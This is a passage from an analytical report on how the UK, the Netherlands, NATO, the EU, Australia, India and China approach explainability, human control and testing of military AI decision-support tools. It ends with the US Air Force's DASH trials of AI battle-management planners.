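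Even a well-tested system can get worse in service as enemies adapt or conditions change. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system may fail six months after passing its tests, and argues that the monitoring duties in JSP 936 are not yet reflected in contracts. The ministry largely agrees, since its organisations reported a "pressing need" for more consistent contract terms. Without such terms, the supplier of the Army's planning aid might have no duty to fix it or to provide the data that would show what went wrong.

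Some AI use may go unnoticed centrally. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This is reasonable for a routine memo, and JSP 936 also makes users of office tools responsible for checking the output. Relying on individual checks is riskier if a plan is later based on the memo.

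The push for commercial models will also make the rules harder to apply. JSP 936 requires teams to document the origin of all training data, including data from third parties. Developers of large language models seldom disclose their training data in that detail, yet the June letter promised to make the most advanced models available as soon as possible at every level of secrecy. The ministry will probably have to treat many of these models as exceptions and manage the extra risk, which makes its own tests more important.

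The Ministry of Defence plans to work with the AI Security Institute, a government body, on ways to quickly evaluate any model from any supplier. Such tests could show how often a model recommends a route along a flooded road. The ministry would have to test officers and software together to learn whether a tired staff officer would notice the error. British officers have already joined one American trial of planning tools, DASH 3.

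## The Netherlands, NATO and the European Union

Dutch plans for military AI focus largely on industry. The country buys much of its military software abroad, so the government first has to decide what to build at home. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defence Strategy for Industry and Innovation 2025–2029* (2025) deals mainly with factories, finance and faster purchasing. It shows how explanation and human control rank among the country's research priorities, but it has no approval procedure like the one in JSP 936.

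### Where explanation appears in the Dutch strategy

The ministry sorted military technology into ten broad areas with 53 sub-areas, and it plans to choose a role for the state in each. The state can be a "smart developer", which helps create a technology, or a "smart buyer", which learns enough to order the right product and leaves development to companies. The ministry also picked five subjects for extra investment: quantum technology, smart materials, space, sensors, and intelligent systems, which include AI and drones. It promised a roadmap for each during 2025, and an annex lists the ambitions the roadmaps would build on.

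Decision support and human control are in the same sub-area, under command and communications. Human-machine teaming is under autonomous and uncrewed systems, although staff officers who use a planning aid need it as much as drone operators do.

The ministry's ambitions for AI include clear responsibilities for data, enough trained staff, and a method for verifying, validating and accrediting AI applications, but do not mention explanation. The ministry instead lists explainable AI under its ambitions for sensors, and wants to use it in software that combines data from many sensors on ships, vehicles and aircraft.

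Explanations are useful when software combines data from several sensors. Suppose a frigate's radar detects a low, fast object, its camera shows only cloud, and its radio receiver picks up a signal typical of a civilian aircraft. The software merges these reports into a single track and labels it "possibly hostile". An operator who sees only the label cannot tell that the sensors disagreed, but could if the display showed what each sensor contributed. The Dutch Ministry of Defence does not specify what such an explanation must show, or to whom.

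The strategy is more exact about other goals. At least half of the sensor technology on Dutch platforms should be Dutch, and by 2030 the ministry wants the conditions for responsible use of uncrewed systems in place, including a capability to test them. The strategy sets no comparable target for how well operators understand a system or how many of its errors they catch. Its funding criteria cover military need, the Dutch position in European supply chains and the case for state support, but not whether users can control the result. The ministry wants developers to consider law and ethics early and to involve the people affected, but it sets no pass-or-fail standard for products.

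### National control and human control

*Analyse Wezenlijke Belangen van de Defensie-basisgebieden* (2025) assesses how each sub-area bears on the country's essential security interests. It is a companion study by TNO, a research institute that works closely with the ministry. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states depart from normal purchasing rules to protect such interests, so a positive assessment can help the ministry buy from a Dutch company more quickly. But TNO assessed most of the sub-areas positively, so the study is a weak guide to priorities.

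In TNO's view, decision support qualifies because commanders who use their own country's information systems are less exposed to foreign influence. Military decisions also depend on Dutch culture and ways of operating, so the software often has to be custom-made. TNO found some Dutch projects in this field, but also heavy dependence on foreign suppliers for the core technology and large applications. It also asked who controls the algorithms in autonomous systems and their updates, since the Netherlands remains responsible for the force its systems use. It expected good human-machine teaming to reduce mental load and mistakes, which might prevent civilian casualties.

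"Control" therefore has two meanings in Dutch planning: an officer's ability to direct and stop the software, and the country's ability to run and change it without a foreign company's permission. The second became a pressing concern when the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over terms of use. A country can have one without the other, because training a neural network domestically does not make it less opaque.

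Ownership still helps with explanation. Engineers who hold the weights and training data can inspect a model for faults, such as the reliance on background that Shaya found with radar images, while a customer who receives only the outputs has to experiment from outside. TNO could have argued for national development on these grounds, but its entries on decision support, autonomy, teaming and AI do not mention explanation.

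### Explanation aboard a warship

An older Dutch plan, Top Sector HTSM's *Roadmap Security* (2022), was more specific. It comes from a public-private partnership for high-tech industry and includes a research programme for naval ships from 2022 to 2027. The ministry's purchasing organisation, TNO and three companies want to connect a ship's combat software with the software that manages its engines, power supply and damage repair. The crew has to fight both the enemy and any fire or flooding on board, and the combined system should recommend a course of action that serves both purposes.

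If a missile approaches a ship while a fire burns near a generator, the radar and the pumps both need electricity. The software might recommend taking power from the engines for two minutes. Before accepting, the officer needs to know that the ship will be unable to turn away during that time.

Top Sector HTSM wanted "explanation facilities" for such tools and suggested basing them on an explicit model. Engineers would describe the mission's goals, the situation and the ship's resources in this model, and the software would reason from it. Its explanations could then be faithful because they would follow the steps it took, as those of early rule-based programs did. But the partners also expected errors in the model and wanted to correct them by learning from data. If a learned correction changes the recommendation, the steps in the explanation may no longer account for it.

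The partners considered explanation essential to "create trust" in the software's reasoning. This is a less demanding goal than calibrated trust, so explanation needs good testing alongside it.

The partners acknowledged that testing was a problem. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software meets its specification, but this is hard for complex autonomous systems and for software that learns. For the long term, the roadmap proposes a monitor, a separate program that checks the system while it operates. On the frigate, a monitor might block any recommendation to fire through airspace where a friendly helicopter is flying. It would react faster than an officer could read an explanation, but would catch only the kinds of error its designers had foreseen.

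The roadmap puts security research at €50 million a year from 2022 to 2025. That sum also covers cybersecurity and sensors, and there is no separate figure for explanation.

### Deciding before the mission or during it

TNO's researchers have spent more effort on human control than on explanation. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) distinguish between prior control, where a person sets a machine's limits before a mission, and real-time control, where a person steps in during it. Real-time control uses more current information than prior control but may leave too little time to think. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, when there is time to think, and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

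Two simple formulas, which are not TNO's, show the trade-off. Let n be the number of moral decisions that arise per hour, s the share that commanders have settled in advance, t the minutes a person needs for each remaining decision, and e the share of advance decisions that events have made wrong. Then

minutes of judgement needed per hour = n × (1 − s) × t

outdated decisions per hour = n × s × e

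An operator with 12 drones, each of which meets such a question every ten minutes, faces 72 questions an hour (n = 72). If each answer takes a minute and a half and nobody has settled any of the questions in advance, the operator needs 108 minutes of judgement every hour. Settling two thirds of them beforehand, with rules such as "do not follow anyone into a hospital", reduces this to 36 minutes. But if one advance decision in 20 is out of date, the drones will act on a wrong one between two and three times an hour. If reading explanations adds 30 seconds to each decision the operator still has to make, the 36 minutes become 48.

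Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including safety and privacy as well as life. Control is meaningful when people have enough time and information to make all such decisions and machines make none. A machine may still carry out a decision a person has already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship its crew selected. It is harder to decide whether this is true of a mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound, and harder still for a robot vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The researchers accept that nobody can define the boundary clearly and that experts will have to judge whether a machine is interpreting its orders or merely executing them.

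Read literally, their definition would also rule out much decision support, because it excludes autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and a ranked list of targets is meant to influence such decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that software which labels contacts as friendly or hostile may lead to the use of force further down the chain. The part about time and information is more useful for such software, because a ministry can test whether officers had enough of both.

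### What TNO and its partners have built and measured

TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* reports two practical results from work with the Dutch ministry, NATO and universities. The first is a prototype delegation system, already used in work with robots, designed to let a person assign tasks in general terms and still adjust the details during the operation. An operator of the drones described above, for example, might delegate "search the eastern bank, stay out of the village" and take back control of a single drone when a boat appears. The second is a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control.

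TNO's page does not describe the prototype's design, how the test scores control or what results people achieved, so it is hard to judge its further claim that AI systems must be able to explain themselves if people are to delegate without losing control. A good test could settle this by giving one group of operators explanations and another none, changing the situation halfway through, and counting how many people in each group withdrew an order that no longer made sense.

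According to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, designers of teams that shift tasks between people and robots lack metrics for human control. In the study, five experts discussed possible measures for a team in which robots recognise morally sensitive situations and pass them to a person. The experts saw value in quantifying how far someone could trace an outcome back to a responsible human, but a discussion among five people can't validate such a measure. The design also has a weakness. If a robot fails to recognise a morally sensitive situation, it will not pass it to a person, and no score for the person would reveal that failure.

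Experts describe control in different terms. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince interviewed twelve specialists from fields such as the military, engineering and philosophy. They used the repertory grid technique, in which people compare concrete examples and name the differences that matter to them, rather than working from a researcher's list. The main themes included autonomy, moral sensitivity and destructiveness. On that basis, a supply drone and a missile defence system could have the same degree of autonomy but need very different kinds of control.

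In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) had already argued that human control is not simply present or absent. They proposed five patterns for organising it and expected the right choice to depend on the setting and on the abilities of the people and machines available. This is more realistic than a single rule, but harder for a buyer, who has to show that the chosen pattern suits the operation.

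### The ELSA Lab Defence

The Netherlands also funds research on the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) of military AI. Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE* reports that the Dutch research council approved five ELSA projects in January 2022, one of them on defence. The Asser Institute's *ELSA Lab Defence* dates the project's start to June 2023 and describes its goal as an independent, consultative "ecosystem" for responsible military AI. TNO's Jurriaan van Diggelen led the project, according to the Asser Institute's *Decision support systems and human machine interaction*, a report on a session at REAIM, the military AI summit that the Dutch government hosted in 2023.

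The lab studies realistic cases, such as software that analyses terrain for helicopter missions, and surveys what soldiers and the public think of military AI. It wants ethical and legal requirements written into specifications and contracts, where they could bind a supplier. Its public descriptions contain plans and methods but no measurements of how well people control a system.

One of the lab's questions is whether to use a complex model or a simpler one that is less accurate but easier to explain. The formula for team accuracy can help answer it. Suppose a complex model picks a safe landing site 95% of the time and the crew catches 30% of its errors, while a simpler model is right 90% of the time. If the crew wrongly rejects 2% of good advice from either model, the team with the complex model is right 94.6% of the time. The simpler model does better only if its explanations help the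 crew catch more than 64% of its errors. That would be difficult, but it might be possible where pilots can compare the stated reason with the ground below them.

### NATO's six principles

In October 2021, NATO adopted its first AI strategy, in which the alliance and its members committed to six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Most have a counterpart in the American principles of 2020.

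Under the principle on explainability and traceability, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. This includes ways of verifying, assessing and validating a system, at NATO or in a member country. Despite its name, the principle, like the American "traceable" principle, requires neither reasons for a particular output nor a log of recommendations. It also requires less than Britain's "understanding" principle.

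Allies had good reasons to keep the wording loose, since they all had to agree to the text despite having different legal systems and very different technical resources. But loose wording causes difficulties in joint operations. If a Dutch officer receives a route from an ally's planning software, the two countries may have interpreted "appropriately understandable" differently, with one providing a two-week course and the other a user manual.

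### The certification standard

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for making the principles more precise. In 2023 it began work on a certification standard that would help companies and institutions check new AI projects against international law and NATO's values. The standard would include quality controls and cover the use of data. NATO wanted concrete checks, especially for governability, traceability and reliability. The work was due to finish by the end of 2024, but as of early December 2026 NATO does not appear to have published a completed standard.

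The emphasis is understandable, because an inspector can press the off switch, look for missing records or repeat a test, but it is harder to certify that an explanation is faithful or that it helps anyone. However, a system could meet a standard built only on the easier checks even if its users accepted all its mistakes. To avoid this, the board could require a trial in which trained users receive some deliberately wrong recommendations, and make the share they reject part of the certificate.

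Commercial models are also hard to certify because they are updated so often. The Pentagon wants new ones within 30 days of release, and a certificate for one version is little evidence about the next. NATO would need either a very quick test or a rule about which changes require retesting. Meanwhile, allies are already buying such software, and NATO itself acquired the Maven targeting system in 2025.

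### NATO's research on human control

NATO's researchers treat human control as an open problem. The programme of one meeting of NATO's Science and Technology Organization lists talks on the ethics of battlefield decision support, trust in AI agents and measuring the performance of teams in which several people control several drones. Another session extended the idea of meaningful human control well beyond its origins in the debate on autonomous weapons, applying it to information operations, where AI writes or detects propaganda. False messages can do harm without any use of weapons, and an officer who has to approve thousands of messages a day has little control over any of them.

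*Team Metrics*, a paper in the collection of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, argues for measuring coordination and readiness across a whole drone team. Measuring a single operator can miss failures between people. For example, two operators may each understand their own drones perfectly, yet each assume that the other has checked a village.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

The European Union has much more detailed rules on explanation and oversight than NATO, but its AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states remain responsible for national security under the EU treaties, and the act also cites international law as the more suitable framework for military AI.

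The exclusion matters because the act covers several of the problems in this field. Its rules for high-risk civilian systems require automatic logs, instructions for interpreting the output, and a way for people to override or stop the system. The people overseeing the system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Neither the American principles nor JSP 936 explicitly requires a log of individual recommendations, so a civilian agency could have stronger protection on this point than a brigade.

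Whether the act applies to a product can depend on how it is used. The act would probably treat the camp's software as high-risk if police at a border post used it to detect approaching people, but it would impose no duties on a purely military version used by soldiers at the camp gate. Products sold for both civilian and military markets are within the act's scope, so armed forces gain some indirect benefit when they buy commercial software. Developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU also have to document them and publish a summary of their training data. That would not satisfy JSP 936, but it gives a defence ministry a starting point.

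### The European Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries develop military equipment together, has tried to fill the gap with advice. In *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence*, Costa Giraldo, De Jonge and colleagues collected the views of experts from industry, universities and ministries. The working group was largely voluntary. EU defence ministries approved the paper on 9 December 2024, and the agency published it in 2025.

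The paper treats testing, human factors and standards as parts of the same problem. It reviews methods and tools for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI, considers the people who use it, and works through military scenarios. It also recommends follow-up work to help ministries and companies plan, buy and test future systems. Costa Giraldo and colleagues call the paper "food for thought", and it is not binding on member states. They expected its recommendations to contribute to a new version of the agency's action plan on AI.

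Its treatment of civilian standards may be the most useful part. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Once the standards exist, a defence ministry can use them even though the act does not apply to it. A civilian method for checking training data or recording a model's errors should work for a planning aid too, and a company that sells to both markets would need only one process.

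Some military problems will still need their own tests. Civilian accuracy standards generally assume that the data in use will resemble the data in testing, but an enemy tries to make it differ by hiding vehicles, jamming sensors or feeding the software false reports. Operators also work under different conditions. The officer at the camp may have a minute to decide and no radio contact, and so cannot ask a colleague about a doubtful recommendation as a bank clerk can.

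### What each body can enforce

The AI Act has the strongest penalties, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, but they do not apply to purely military systems. The EU has more influence over these systems through its funding. The European Defence Fund, which supports joint research and development, may not finance lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over strikes against people. A company that ignores this condition can lose its grant. The condition does not cover software that only advises or define how much control is enough.

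NATO works by consensus and cannot fine an ally or ground its systems. It can set conditions for software it buys itself, and a finished certification standard could become influential if national buyers started to ask for it. Until then, each country interprets the six principles for itself. The European Defence Agency has to rely on persuasion. TNO has only an advisory role, but its advice reaches the officials who write the contracts.

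That leaves the Dutch Ministry of Defence with the most direct power over what its officers receive. It can refuse a product, withhold payment or require a supplier to prove that trained users catch a certain share of errors. Its dependence on foreign suppliers weakens this power, because a large American company may choose to lose a small customer rather than redesign its software. The ministry already wants to pool orders with other countries so that factories can produce at a larger scale. The countries could also agree on shared acceptance tests, since a supplier would find it harder to refuse ten ministries that all asked for the same test.

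## Australia, India and China

Australia's defence scientists have worked on what a supplier should have to show before an armed force accepts its AI, a question the Dutch strategy leaves open. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021) gives project teams a checklist, a table for tracking ethical risks and a draft plan for contractors to fill in. The method came out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra and is not official policy.

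### Five questions from a workshop

The workshop brought together 104 people from 45 organisations. About half of them used an online platform to propose statements about ethical AI, attach evidence for or against them and vote. They produced 84 statements. One went forward if more than 80% of voters agreed with it and it had enough evidence and enough contributors. The organisers then consulted defence officials and sorted the results into 20 topics under five headings, or "facets". Each facet asks a question:

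- Responsibility: who is responsible for AI?
- Governance: how do people control it?
- Trust: how can people trust it?
- Law: how can they use it lawfully?
- Traceability: how do they record what it did?

This procedure favoured statements that people already agreed on, because evidence against a statement cancelled out evidence for it. That is sensible for compiling a checklist but poor for settling a dispute, such as whether explanations help operators catch errors. The report discloses that Devitt also ran the company that licensed the voting platform.

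Participants wanted AI decisions to be explainable, but Devitt and colleagues warn that too much transparency can overload operators and that some explanations increase automation bias. They therefore set no general standard and leave the organisations that certify or buy a system to decide how much explanation it must give.

They are firmer about records. They want the department to keep a record of the basis for each AI decision, as Australian law on government records may require, so that investigators can "rewind" a decision that went wrong. This goes further than the American and British rules.

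They also want two kinds of confidence score. The usual score shows how sure the software is of its label. The second would show whether the object belongs to any class the software knows. Many classifiers can't supply the second because of the function, called softmax, that produces the first:

share for one class = e^(score for that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all known classes

Suppose a classifier knows only patrol boats, training ships and tankers, and it gives a whaler scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 for those classes. Softmax converts the scores to 73%, 16% and 11%. These percentages always add up to 100%, so the officer sees a fairly confident "patrol boat" even though the classifier has no whaler class. A warning that the object is probably unfamiliar might be more useful than an ordinary confidence label.

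### The checklist, the risk matrix and the contractor's plan

The checklist has six steps. A project team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI supports, and how people and software will work together without misuse. It then names its ethical framework, brings in experts and tests the system.

The risk matrix turns these intentions into tasks. Devitt and colleagues fill in one row, on bias, as an example. The last column below shows an invented row on explanation for the software that guards the camp.

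| Heading | Example by Devitt and colleagues | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI project activity | Design the screen that shows why a threat score rose |
| Ethical issue | Unjust bias in the algorithm | Explainability |
| Risk to the project | High | High |
| Action | Evaluate bias and remove it | Give 30 trained guards 50 alerts each, 10 of them wrong; half the guards see explanations |
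| Timeline | First and second quarters | Third quarter |
| Outcome | Less risk to the project, such as more support from stakeholders | Guards with explanations reject at least 70% of wrong alerts and at most 5% of right ones |
| Person responsible | "Stakeholder #1" | The project's human-factors lead |
| Status | 50% complete | Not started |

In the example on bias, "risk" means risk to the project's objectives and the outcome is stakeholder support, so a team could complete the row without showing that the software had become less biased. The invented row sets a checkable result. Guards who only just met both limits would be right on 90% of the alerts, compared with 80% if they accepted every one, and the group without explanations would show whether the explanations had helped. The matrix allows both kinds of row. Its main strength is that it puts a name beside each risk.

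For projects above a level of ethical risk that the method does not specify, the contractor would also write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The plan has to answer the five questions above. It also covers how the software fits its operators, how the contractor will supervise subcontractors, and at which design milestones the contractor will test whether the system's demands match the operators' skills and training. Officials could use the plan in the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.

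The published version was a draft for comment and sets no minimum standard. The department would learn from it what the contractor intends to do, but someone on the buying side would still have to write the required level of explanation into the contract. Otherwise, the contractor would in effect choose that level.

### One operator and seventeen vehicles

In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) made the first formal attempt to apply the method. They imagined a future command system based on Allied IMPACT, a research prototype that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built together. In a 2018 exercise, the prototype let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle usually needs about four people, so the same work might otherwise have taken 68.

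The prototype includes a module that explains recommendations on request and another that records where data came from. But an operator with 17 vehicles has little time to ask for explanations. Defence scientists were working on ways to estimate mental load from voice and eye movements, so that a later system could hold back less urgent information from an overloaded operator.

That would address the old problem of too much transparency, but it would be unclear whether an operator is to blame for a decision made without a report that the system hid and that later proved vital. Gaetjens and colleagues asked the department how much an AI system must explain before it is reasonable to hold operators and commanders accountable for acting on its recommendations. They recommended an accountability framework to answer this question. They also suggested that a less efficient algorithm may be a better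 aid than the fastest or most accurate one if it comes closer to the way people are supposed to make the decision.

They also warn about allied software. The prototype's parts came from several countries, and even these close partners did not fully disclose how their components worked, which made exhaustive testing extremely difficult. The same lack of disclosure could limit explanations. If an Australian display shows that the system chose a route because a foreign module rated it safest, the operator knows which module to ask about but not why it gave that rating.

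The study is a modest trial of the method. It took the equivalent of one full-time person three months, used only parts of the checklist, and had an author who also helped develop the method. Gaetjens and colleagues found the framework effective for thinking about risk but asked for clearer definitions, a guidebook for each tool and a simple 1-to-3 rating of each topic's importance. No operator used the imagined system, so the study can't show whether the method leads to better decisions.

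### Explanations for commanders

The University of Melbourne's work for the same defence science agency comes closer to testing that. Tim Miller's team started from theories of how people understand complex situations, then built a model that extracts an AI system's decision process and presents it to commanders as an explanation. Engineers usually start from whatever a network's mathematics makes easy to display and hope it suits the user.

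People who received these explanations allocated resources better and trusted the AI planner more than people who received none. The gain in performance is encouraging, but the university's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. It also does not separate how well people accepted good plans from how well they rejected bad ones, and in the Australian student experiments all the improvement came from accepting good plans. A comparison with a simpler explanation would have shown whether the theory behind the model mattered or whether any explanation would have worked as well.

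### What changed in Australia in 2026

The Australian Department of Defence's last two plans for defence research each set six priorities. The *Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2024) listed hypersonics, directed energy, trusted autonomy, quantum technology, information warfare and long-range fires. The *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) keeps quantum technology, combines long-range fires with hypersonic weapons, and narrows directed energy to high-energy lasers. It drops information warfare as a heading and adds AI and undersea warfare.

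EX2's *Defence launches the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls those last two "all-new". They are new only as national priorities, since the 2024 strategy already listed both under AUKUS, Australia's defence partnership with Britain and the United States.

Australia's defence department has replaced the term "trusted autonomy" with "autonomous systems", but it still wants "sophisticated and trusted autonomy" in its decision-making systems and uncrewed vehicles, according to Information Age's *Australia unveils high-tech defence roadmap* (2026). The same article describes more substantial additions. The armed forces must prepare to use AI in command and control and in targeting, and the department wants work on certifying AI "tool chains", the software developers use to build, train and update a model.

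Certifying the tool chain makes sense when models change every few months, because inspectors could approve the process once instead of reviewing every version. Certification would give some assurance that a developer had controlled its data and tested its updates, but much less that an officer can tell when the latest version is wrong.

In March 2026, the Australian Department of Defence separately published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). In a public summary, the department commits to lawful use and to an "informed, risk-based approach" that preserves individual accountability for decisions made with AI. This makes Gaetjens and colleagues' question more pressing, because people can fairly be held accountable for a decision based on an AI recommendation only if they had some way to judge the recommendation.

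Critics doubt that Australia's rules for military AI have kept pace with its spending. *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (The Strategist, 2026) cites about A$425 billion in planned investment in military capability by 2035–36, with AI in almost every part of the budget. It calls for auditable records when AI advises on high-stakes decisions, and for thresholds that deliberately slow decisions where a conflict could escalate. The second proposal is unusual, since most defence ministries want AI to speed up decisions, but it would also give people time to read an explanation.

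### India's framework for evaluating AI

India's armed forces put more weight on evaluation. General Anil Chauhan, then the country's most senior officer, and Samir Kamat, head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework on 17 October 2024. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) lists the framework's five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework sets criteria for judging a system against these principles, and a set of guidelines covers what developers should do at each stage of building one.

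Transparency is the hardest of the five to turn into a test, because the word covers several things. An evaluator could easily check whether the developer has documented the training data, but that has little to do with any particular output. A faithfulness test would check whether the explanation identifies what influenced the output. Suppose the software gives a vehicle a threat score of 0.80 and the explanation highlights its gun. If hiding the gun lowers the score to 0.30, and hiding an equally large patch elsewhere instead lowers it only to 0.75, that is fair evidence that the gun mattered. However, hiding part of an image can also confuse a network because the result looks unnatural. Neither test involves an operator, so finding out whether the explanation helps anyone would require a trial like the one in the invented row of the risk matrix.

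General Chauhan emphasised the enemy more. According to Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*, he wanted systems that work as intended and also withstand attack. These aims can conflict with transparency. A detailed explanation of what raises a threat score helps a guard, but an opponent who captures it learns what to hide. An evaluator might therefore have to approve different explanations for different users and reserve the most detailed ones for secure sites.

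General Chauhan credited the framework to the Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory. Its staff know the technology, but DRDO also develops military systems, so its testers may be judging their colleagues' work. Britain has a similar problem in cases where the organisation that wants a system can also approve its risk.

A year after the launch, Gowri (2025) described ETAI alongside the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, which guide and support the adoption of AI across the three services. The framework evidently still had a place in Indian policy, but a system that an evaluator had rejected or sent back for changes would be better evidence of its use. JSA, an Indian law firm, considers weak coordination and a lack of legal force the main obstacles to putting such policies into practice, and reports that experts want a regulator for defence AI. A regulator outside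 DRDO could also address the problem of independence.

### What Chinese military writing can reveal

The best public evidence on China comes from what officers and engineers write for each other. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022. In them, officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence industry engineers and academics discuss the obstacles China faces in developing and using military AI.

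Such articles are useful because their authors have some reason to be candid, since an engineer who wants a fault fixed has to describe it. Official plans mainly announce goals. An earlier CSET study called high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice" and recommended also reading what officers and engineers write. The same caution applies to official assurances that people will keep control of AI, including those China has given in talks with the United States.

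The 59 articles have limits as evidence. A researcher seeking funds may exaggerate a problem, and an officer may avoid one that would embarrass a superior. The articles can show which worries experts were able to publish, but not how many people in the PLA share them. They also predate the wide use of chatbots, so they reveal little about how Chinese officers regard a language model that explains its own plan in fluent prose.

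More recent studies examine what the PLA wants to acquire and how it would integrate it. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, identify integration as the key to "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into every part of warfare. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models. If the PLA is using such models, its staffs have the same reason as Western ones to doubt that the models' explanations are faithful.

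In *China bets big on military AI*, Bresnick, an outside analyst, tentatively suggests that centralised decision-making could limit what the PLA gains from AI decision support. One possible reason is that the officer who sees the software's reasons is often not the one who decides. A recommendation that passes through several headquarters may reach the top as a single line, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Centralisation could also help, since each level is another chance to notice a mistake, provided that subordinates feel free to point it out.

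Researchers would need other documents to establish what the PLA requires. A tender that demanded an explanation function would show that a buyer wanted one. A contract that tied payment to a test of that function would be stronger evidence, and a record of officers rejecting bad advice from an AI system in an exercise would be stronger still. A journal article that calls for explainable AI is much weaker evidence than any of these, and its author may be calling for it because nobody has supplied it.

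### Who checks the explanation

Under the Australian method, the buyer or certifier decides how much explanation is enough, and the contractor plans most of the tests. That suits a country with a capable defence science agency, but it depends on officials who know what to ask for. India's framework gives the evaluator a larger role, with written criteria for judging the developer's work. The published evidence does not make clear who has this role in China. If central commanders there rely on summaries from below, the officers who prepare those summaries may be the last people able to check the reasons.

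A tester can examine far more cases than a commander, but may still miss misleading explanations. If a tester checks n explanations and finds none that misstates the reason for an output, the true rate of misleading explanations could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 300 explanations, that is 1%. An operator with 17 vehicles, each producing a recommendation every ten minutes, would receive 102 an hour, and could see about one misleading explanation an hour even if the system had passed this test without an error. The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those in service.

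So some of the checking falls to the commander, who has the least time for it. Devitt and colleagues recall the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded a civilian signal, and the aircraft was climbing. But several of the crew remembered the system identifying a fighter, and reported that the aircraft was descending. The captain believed a coordinated attack was under way, which was plausible because speedboats were already attacking the ship. A fuller explanation of the correct reading might have changed little, since the crew had misread what was already on their screens. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could instead present the commander with alternatives to the attack scenario. On the *Vincennes*, it might have described what an airliner on a scheduled route would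 be doing, so that the captain could compare this with the climbing aircraft.

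## Trials of AI planning tools with officers, 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force has been testing software that can give a commander many options within seconds. The trials, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), take place in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. Serving battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle, try out the tools, so DASH avoids the main weakness of the experiments that used students.

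Each round lasts about two weeks. Software teams, mostly from companies, build tools while battle managers sit beside them and point out mistakes. The Air Force chooses the tasks from its Transformational Model, which divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

### DASH 1 and DASH 2

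In the first round, in April 2025, the tools had to work out what a commander could do about a unit or event, such as strike, rescue or resupply, and which of those actions the rules allowed. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario without the tools, then similar ones with them. Henley (2025), writing for the Air Force's public affairs staff in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that average decision time fell to about a seventh and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone.

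Everyone did the run without tools first, so practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain, though probably not most of it. The Air Force also reported that the software's errors were "on par with human error". If that refers to the error rate, the number of wrong solutions tripled along with the number of valid ones.

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested AI tools for matching weapons to targets. This task is complex because a strike may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link between them. Six companies and one military team built tools that ranked the available options. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems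 in an hour. For one company, a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, who helps to oversee the work, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI had produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the AI's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. An experienced officer would know that cloud can hide a target from such a weapon, but could easily overlook the error in an otherwise sensible plan. Claude blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to make fewer mistakes.

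The Air Force has not said whether the tool with 70% validity was one of the two that produced 6,000 solutions, so combining the figures is only illustrative:

6,000 proposals an hour × 30% invalid = 1,800 invalid proposals an hour

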